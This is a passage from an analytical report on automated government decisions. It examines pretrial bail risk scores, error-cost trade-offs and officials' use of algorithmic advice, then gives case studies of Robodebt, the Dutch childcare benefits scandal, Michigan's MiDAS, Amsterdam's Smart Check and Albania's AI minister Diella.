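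Ben-Michael and colleagues have published their data, so testing a newer model on the same cases would cost little. The testers would need to check that the outcomes weren't in the model's training data.

### How the cost of each error changes the verdict

Comparing two decision-makers is easy when one of them makes fewer errors of both kinds. Suppose instead that system X makes 10 false negatives and 30 false positives, while system Y makes 20 and 12 on the same cases. Y makes fewer errors in total, 32 against 40, but choosing it for that reason assumes that both kinds are equally bad. If a false negative costs 1 and a false positive costs *c*, X is better when

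$$10 + 30c < 20 + 12c \qquad\text{so}\qquad c < \frac{10}{18} \approx 0.56$$

X is better only if demanding bail unnecessarily is less than about 56% as bad as releasing someone who goes on to offend.

Ben-Michael and colleagues did this calculation for Dane County. Taking new offences as the outcome, they could conclude that the judge was better than the score alone only if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the evidence was ambiguous. The score was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100. If the two errors are equally bad, this result therefore doesn't show that the judge beat the score, although the paper's summary says that replacing the judge gave worse classification.

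The threshold also depends on which outcome one counts. In the 2024 draft, it was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent offences. Only about 5% of defendants had a violent offence recorded against them, so most people the score flagged for bail would not have hurt anyone. But violent offences are what people most want to prevent. Anyone who thinks a violent offence is at least three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail has a *c* of a third or less, which falls in the ambiguous range.

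The New York estimates avoid this problem by holding the number of people jailed fixed. If the algorithm jails as many people as the judges do, and the people it releases commit fewer offences, it must have jailed more people who would have offended and fewer who would not. It then makes fewer errors of both kinds and is better at any value of *c*. However, this result depends on the assumptions about people whom every judge jailed.

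No court publishes its value of *c*, and judges seem to have different ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that some of the difference between strict and lenient judges comes from which error they are more anxious to avoid rather than how well they predict. An automated system would need one value, or a rule for choosing it, to apply to everybody. With a single value, the system would also treat a stolen bicycle and a stabbing as equally bad failures unless its designers separated them.

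### What officials do with advice

A score can predict well without improving decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask separately whether a tool predicts anything, whether it beats judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it, and success on one question doesn't guarantee success on the next.

Existing pretrial tools predict which defendants will get into trouble better than chance. In a review of six tools, including COMPAS and the one in Dane County, when one defendant who got into trouble was compared with one who didn't, the tools gave the first a higher score about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

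Such scores have had little effect on decisions. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm. A review of 22 observational studies of courts and corrections found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending. The reviewers considered more than half of those studies to be at serious risk of bias, so the findings are weak evidence that the scores caused the reductions.

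An algorithm's advice may matter most when an official is undecided. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man who was accused of attacking his fiancée, had other cases pending and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail. The official called the decision "a close call" and said he would go along with the algorithm's assessment, which favoured release.

Whether officials should override a score more or less often depends on who they are and what they know. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted little misconduct. Judges in Virginia use a risk score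 in sentencing, and they departed from it to give Black defendants longer sentences, which is a reason to worry about discretion. The score's influence declined over time, so the judges don't seem to have grown dependent on it.

In a trial outside the courts, reported in 2022, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills let child-protection workers see a risk score for randomly selected reports of maltreatment. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when workers had seen the score. This result is more encouraging than Dane County's, and the trial measured harm to children instead of agreement with a prediction. However, it covered only one setting, and workers still made the decisions.

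Workers on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide whether a call needs investigation. For a time, a software fault caused some wrong scores to be shown, which created a natural experiment. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers couldn't see the correct score, but they had other information about the family. If they had had as little freedom to override the software as Australia's home-care assessors, more of its errors would have become decisions.

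The volunteers in the hiring experiment, who deferred to an AI system that lacked the most important fact, did less well at this. They had no experience of the job, and they had read persuasive reasoning, while the hotline workers saw only a number. How a system presents its advice can matter too. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults in situations designed to bring out common biases. Some had to click for AI advice, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged reflection. The advice could reduce bias, but by how much depended on its design and on the bias. The participants were members of the public, so agencies would have to repeat the test with their own staff.

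### Why New York and Wisconsin differ

The Dane County score also did badly when the researchers considered it alone, so the different results can't be fully explained by the fact that New York's algorithm decided and Wisconsin's only advised.

Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm from a huge number of local cases, using a method that can find complicated patterns, while the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for a few factors and was designed for use across the country. In Dane County, people with high scores for risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores, and Griffin and colleagues consider this weakness one of the most likely reasons for the trial's result. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) cites research on data from Florida and Kentucky which found that models of reoffending predict poorly when moved between jurisdictions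 and need retraining on local cases. Local data may have mattered more than a complicated method, since studies disagree about whether machine learning predicts better than simpler formulas from the short lists of facts that courts record.

The comparisons also differed in whether the algorithm had to be as strict as the judges. In the simulation that reduced crime, the New York algorithm had to jail the same share of people as the judges, so it could reduce crime only by better choosing whom to jail. Dane County's score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. A fairer test of the score's predictions would limit its bail recommendations to the riskiest 25% of cases.

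The decisions also had different effects. Jail prevents most new offences outside it, at least temporarily, but many people in Dane County could pay their bail and go home. Griffin and colleagues estimate that requiring bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. This helps explain why the trial had no effect on offending, but not why the score failed to improve the judge's classification of defendants, which depends on how they would behave if released without bail.

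MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the same score as part of wider policy reforms. The county released more defendants and saw no increase in missed court dates or new charges, but the new policies may account for most of this result. To find out whether the tool or the setting explains the Wisconsin result, researchers could train a model on Dane County's own cases and repeat the trial with it.

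### What a bail decision is for

All these studies judge decisions by whether they match a later event chosen by the researchers. At the time of the trial, Wisconsin's constitution allowed judges to require cash bail only to ensure that defendants returned to court, but Ben-Michael and colleagues' main published results count new offences. If a judge released a habitual shoplifter because he always attended his hearings, she would have followed the law, but this measure would have counted her decision as an error if he stole again.

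The measure also counts cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have offended without it, whether or not bail would have stopped him. If 250 of 1,000 defendants would offend when released on a signature, and bail would deter only 50 of them (in line with the estimate of about 5% of all defendants), the measure counts bail as correct for all 250, even though it would not stop the other 200. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a correct decision may depend on how a person would behave under each option, but measuring that would have required stronger assumptions, which they wanted to avoid.

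The error counts also leave out what jail does to people. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang found in 2018 that holding defendants before trial made them more likely to plead guilty and less likely to have a formal job later. These harms affect people who would have offended as well as those who wouldn't, so detaining someone can do more harm than good even when the prediction is correct.

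Like the fairness criteria that Green criticises, these studies take the choice between release and bail as given, but courts have other options. In New York, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found in 2020 that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by about a fifth among people summoned for minor offences. For defendants who would otherwise forget, a reminder costs less than jail or a risk score. Harris County, Texas, stopped requiring cash bail for most minor offences. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety* reports that the share of people arrested for such offences who had to post a cash bond fell from over 85% in 2015 to about 14%. Comparisons over time can't prove that the reform made the county safer.

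People also disagree about whether preventing offences is a proper reason to jail someone who hasn't been convicted. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1987 that courts may hold dangerous defendants before trial, and supporters can point out that an arrest requires some evidence of a crime. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argued in 2018 that an accusation doesn't justify jailing a person for future risk if the state couldn't jail an equally risky person who hadn't been accused. On her view, jailing a defendant because he will probably steal again may be wrong even if the forecast is right, and a study that counts his detention as a success uses the wrong standard.

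## Case reports of automated government decisions

Inquiry reports and court rulings are some of the best evidence on how automated government fails. Inquiries and courts can demand internal emails and question officials, so they can find out why a government adopted a system and why it kept using it after people complained. Field comparisons measure how often decisions go wrong, but they rarely show these reasons.

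### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used an automated process, which people came to call Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their earnings. The software followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, reported on it in 2023. The commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the steps:

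1. The Department of Human Services obtained employers' figures for what each person had earned, often covering a whole financial year, from the tax office.
2. Software compared these figures with what the person had declared.
3. If they differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
4. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
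5. Wherever this average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the software recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back with a 10% penalty.

By law, each fortnight's benefit depended on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, so the fourth step could assign people debts they did not owe.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and claims A$500 a fortnight from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the July-to-June financial year, and the software divides it by 26.

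| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | A$1,000 | A$500 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$300 |
| Overpayment across those 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$2,600 |

The department would demand A$2,860, including the penalty, from someone who owed nothing. If she went online and truthfully confirmed that she had earned A$13,000 that year, her answer would trigger the debt. The commission found that people who confirmed their annual earnings got no warning of this.

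Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. But in an analysis reported in ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the social security researcher Peter Whiteford found that almost nobody with earnings while on these benefits earned a completely stable amount.

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years without causing a scandal. Each year, officials examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files with mismatches and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and removed officials from most of these cases. A mismatch could justify an investigation without proving that someone owed a debt.

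The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The department measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, according to passages of the commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Both numbers rose whether or not the debts were real, an example of Goodhart's law. In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people had contacted the department, which implied that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

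### How Robodebt lasted four years

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. It also falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave him a misleading account of the legal advice. He reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited his report to defend the system. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of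 corruption. The commission didn't refer the two officials to prosecutors because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal trial.

People could also appeal to a tribunal, and many won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 in which it accepted averaging. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, held that averaging itself was unlawful.

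The department complied with the rulings in individual cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do this because the tribunal heard these cases in private and didn't publish its decisions. An appeal would have taken the question to a public hearing, but the department never appealed. An internal recommendation in May 2018 contained a warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

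Two people went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling. In the second, the government's most senior legal adviser concluded that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, and the government then agreed to a court declaration to that effect. The minister announced in November 2019 that the department would stop relying on averaging alone.

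By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Some people did owe what the department had taken from them, since their debts were at least that large when it recalculated them from better evidence. But the government had no right to demand any of the money on the basis of averaging.

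The government cancelled the debts, promised refunds and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. After the Royal Commission uncovered documents that the claimants had never seen, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving the second settlement, Beach (2026) called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt had contributed to the death.

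### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to them. From 2013 it used a statistical model trained on past applications to give new ones a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this factor was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

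A high score only started a check, and much of the harm came from officials' later decisions. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share lost the whole benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If the parents had receipts for only €1,800, the authority could reclaim the entire €10,000. It also found that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

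Some families got into trouble without a high score. An anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies, and in one case it stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used the same agency. It did not first establish that each of them had done anything wrong. According to Amnesty, the government expected its anti-fraud work to recover at least as much money as it cost. As in Australia, money wrongly claimed from a parent would have counted towards that target.

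The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept pursuing the story. But the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, blamed the administrative courts as well as ministers, officials and parliament itself. The government resigned the following month and offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

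A more accurate score that left out citizenship would have been fairer and might have spared many families a check. It wouldn't have helped a family missing €200 of receipts, because the model wasn't used to decide how much to reclaim.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using software called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud by looking for mismatches between what claimants and their employers had reported. According to allegations that a federal appeals court summarised in 2019, the software spread a worker's earnings over a three-month period and treated it as fraud if the worker had reported no income for any one week in that period. This is similar to the mistake in Robodebt.

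MiDAS sent people a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. If they didn't answer within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud. It sent many of the questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The state then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so someone with a supposed overpayment of $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

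The state later reviewed the fraud findings:

| How the state reached the finding | Number of findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 wrong findings. The lower error rate where people took part suggests that they caught some mistakes, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. An error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud, so requiring a human signature would not have been enough. In a 2022 survey of 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green similarly found that the oversight often gave people no meaningful control.

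MiDAS's worst mistake was to treat a discrepancy or a failure to reply as evidence of dishonesty. An employer may have recorded the wrong date, or a worker may have misunderstood a form. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and MiDAS had almost no information about anyone's intentions.

Claimants sued in 2015, and that year Michigan stopped letting the software make fraud findings by itself. State auditors criticised the system in 2016, and in 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, notes that one administrative decision started the system, while undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

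Dedyaev thinks that welfare systems tend to drift from supporting people towards controlling them, because governments can count money saved and violations detected within a budget cycle but can't easily count the crises they prevented. The incentives in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan fit this explanation. But he examined only six American systems and didn't choose them to be representative, so his study can't show how common the drift is.

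### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it built Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications to investigate. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can interpret, used 15 characteristics, and left out nationality, gender and postcode. Officials would still investigate the flagged applications and make the decisions.

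The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tested whether the false positive rate was the same across groups. The first version was more likely to wrongly flag migrants, even though it had no information about nationality. The developers changed how much weight each past case had in the training data, and the difference shrank.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias had changed direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. The pilot also produced no good evidence that the model was better than city staff at choosing whom to investigate. The city dropped the model that November.

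The tests before the pilot measured fairness on past cases, which differed from new ones. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the training data had the same selective labels problem as bail records. The sample was also small, and the developers divided it further by nationality and gender, so a correction could easily have fitted chance patterns in the data. Even a perfect correction for one measure of fairness would have left others unequal, as the fairness theorems imply.

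The city's council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed the project throughout. They objected to treating people who ask for help as potential fraudsters. No fairness test could settle this objection, because a model that made equally few mistakes about every group would still treat people that way.

Smart Check's failure did much less harm than the others because the city had defined success in advance, tested the model on live cases, and was willing to stop. If the city had governed by reasoning alone, it would have launched the corrected model after the model passed the tests on past data.

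### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's website, which people use to find documents and services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister and the task of fighting corruption in public procurement, the process by which governments choose suppliers.

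A year later, Diella's avatar had appeared at international conferences, according to Jakes in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*. But IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) described its work on tenders as still to come, and noted that the government had not yet fully explained how it would oversee them. In November 2026 the government used a video message from the avatar to present a plan to centralise procurement, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports. None of these reports describes a tender that Diella decided, so there is no basis yet for judging its accuracy or fairness.

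By Diella's first anniversary, AKSHI, the agency that developed it, was under investigation for rigging tenders, a coincidence that ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) calls ironic. According to IntelliNews, prosecutors accuse senior officials of favouring a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but none of the four had been indicted by August 2026. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

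The investigation is therefore not evidence that the software is corrupt, but it does weaken the argument that a machine can clean up procurement because nobody can bribe it. People still write the requirements that bidders must meet, supply the data and maintain the system. If an official requires a certificate that only one company holds, even software that can't be bribed will award that company the contract. To prevent this, the government would need people outside the agency to check the requirements and the software.

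### Which faults better reasoning could have fixed

| Case | Fault in reasoning | Fault in aims, law or conduct | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight | Savings targets, no legal basis, concealed advice | Press, tribunal rulings, court cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Counted foreign citizenship as a sign of risk | Full repayment for small gaps, presumption of fraud | Ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament |
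| MiDAS | Treated mismatches and silence as dishonesty | Severe penalties, notices that people didn't see | Claimants' lawyers, auditors |
| Smart Check | A correction for bias that failed on new cases | Dispute over screening applicants at all | The city's own pilot |
| Diella | No tender decisions to assess | Alleged corruption in the agency that built it | Prosecutors |

We can separate these faults by imagining the same institution with a perfect reasoner in place of its software. In Michigan, such a reasoner would have prevented much of the harm, because it would have seen from the files that most mismatches had innocent explanations. But it couldn't have learned anything from the silence of people who had never seen the questionnaire, so it would have had to reach them another way.

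In the Netherlands, a perfect reasoner that applied the law as the highest court then read it would still have demanded €10,000 from a family because receipts for €200 were missing. It would have done so more consistently than officials did, so fewer families might have escaped through an official's leniency or oversight.

The government's own lawyers noticed the faulty reasoning at the centre of Robodebt before the scheme began, but officials wanted the savings and kept the warning out of the cabinet proposal. A capable language model asked to check the plan would probably notice the same fault today, but officials could have left out its warning too. Better reasoning would have helped only if it had reached someone willing to act on it, or if the system itself had been able to refuse to carry out the plan.

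Robodebt's aims also rested on a doubtful view of how common welfare fraud was. Ministers presented the scheme alongside a crackdown on cheats, but the Royal Commission heard that fraud was minuscule, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. When fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. For example, if 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 900 guilty people and 4,950 innocent ones.

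### What appeals can reveal

In Robodebt, tribunal members hearing appeals could see payslips that contradicted the debts. The department's own measures showed managers that reviews and savings were rising, but couldn't reveal these contradictions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's view that much of the distress could have been avoided if the government had heeded the tribunal or taken the question to a court.

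The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 debts, of which 2,000 are wrong, and a tribunal decides every appeal correctly. If 5% of the people with wrong debts appeal, and 1% of the others do, the tribunal hears 180 appeals and 100 of them succeed. The success rate is 56%, although only 20% of the debts are wrong. Now suppose the agency's letters are so confusing that only 1% of the people with wrong debts appeal. Successful appeals fall from 100 to 20 and the success rate falls from 56% to 20%, which makes the system look more accurate even though 2,000 debts are still wrong.

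The department didn't explain in its Robodebt letters how it had calculated a debt. Kyrou counts 545 tribunal decisions, about one for every 800 people affected, and a manager could easily have mistaken that low rate for a sign that people were satisfied.

Appeals are much better evidence about a method than about an error rate. A successful appeal against one caseworker's mistake reveals little about other files, but when software applies the same faulty rule to everyone, one appeal that identifies the fault is evidence about every case in which the rule mattered. Carney's ruling of March 2017 provided such evidence more than two and a half years before the government stopped using averaging. An agency that automates a decision should therefore give each successful appeal more attention than it did when officials made the decision.

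Appeals can't correct everything. A tribunal tests decisions against the law, so Dutch parents got little help from judges who thought the law required full repayment. An agency can also avoid a ruling that would protect everyone else by settling with anyone who looks likely to win, as the Australian department tried to do in the first Federal Court case. A class action makes this harder because the agency has to answer for all the claims together.

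The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route of review for automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms for expert scrutiny, a body to monitor and audit such systems, and publication of the tribunal's important welfare rulings. Kyrou describes legislation for a new tribunal that must publish its significant decisions, can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and must report systemic problems to ministers. He is confident that these powers and duties together would stop another Robodebt. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems. The home-care tool that Australia made mandatory in 2025, without a trial or an override, somewhat supports his view.

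### A system that offers help

Los Angeles County uses a model to search its records for people at high risk of losing their homes, and staff contact them to offer money and other support. Dedyaev reports that the county submitted the programme to an independent experiment and that preliminary assessments found a substantial reduction in homelessness. The results could still change, but this is better evidence than most government systems have.

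The model is the same general kind as many fraud detectors, and it makes mistakes. When it wrongly flags someone, the county pays for help that person would have managed without. In Michigan, a false positive meant an accusation and a debt. Dedyaev concludes that the decisive difference between support and control is who bears the consequences of errors. This is partly true by definition, because he also classifies the systems by who bears the consequences of false positives. It is still useful advice for a government choosing where to try an uncertain model first.

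When the model misses someone who needs help, that person may lose their home, but the mistake doesn't affect the county in the same way as a false positive. The person is also unlikely to complain, because they don't know there was a list. A fair assessment of the programme has to count these false negatives and compare the total with the number of people caseworkers would have missed without the model.

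### Why failures fill the record

We can't use the cases described here to estimate how often automated government fails, or whether it fails more often than officials do. Governments set up inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, and a benefits system that pays the right amount on time leads to no lawsuits or resignations and very little journalism. Suppose governments run 1,000 automated systems, of which 50 fail badly, and investigators report on 20 of the failures and one success. About 95% of the reported systems would be failures, although the true failure rate is 5%.

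The record may also make machines look worse than people because their errors attract more attention. One caseworker's mistake rarely causes a scandal, but a faulty automated rule can harm thousands of people, who can find each other and sue. This attention partly distorts the comparison, but the speed of automated systems is a real danger. Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year. At its height, the automated system sent out 20,000 letters a week.

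Other failures go unrecorded. People who don't understand a decision may simply pay, and people a system overlooks may never learn it exists. Amsterdam's project is well documented partly because the city let reporters examine it, and a more secretive city with a worse model might have escaped notice.

Random audits would correct for much of this, because they don't depend on anyone complaining. Checking 400 randomly chosen Robodebts against the recipients' payslips would have given the error rate to within about five percentage points. But the department had the results of its pilot in 2015 and went ahead anyway, so the auditors would also need to report to someone with the power to stop the system.
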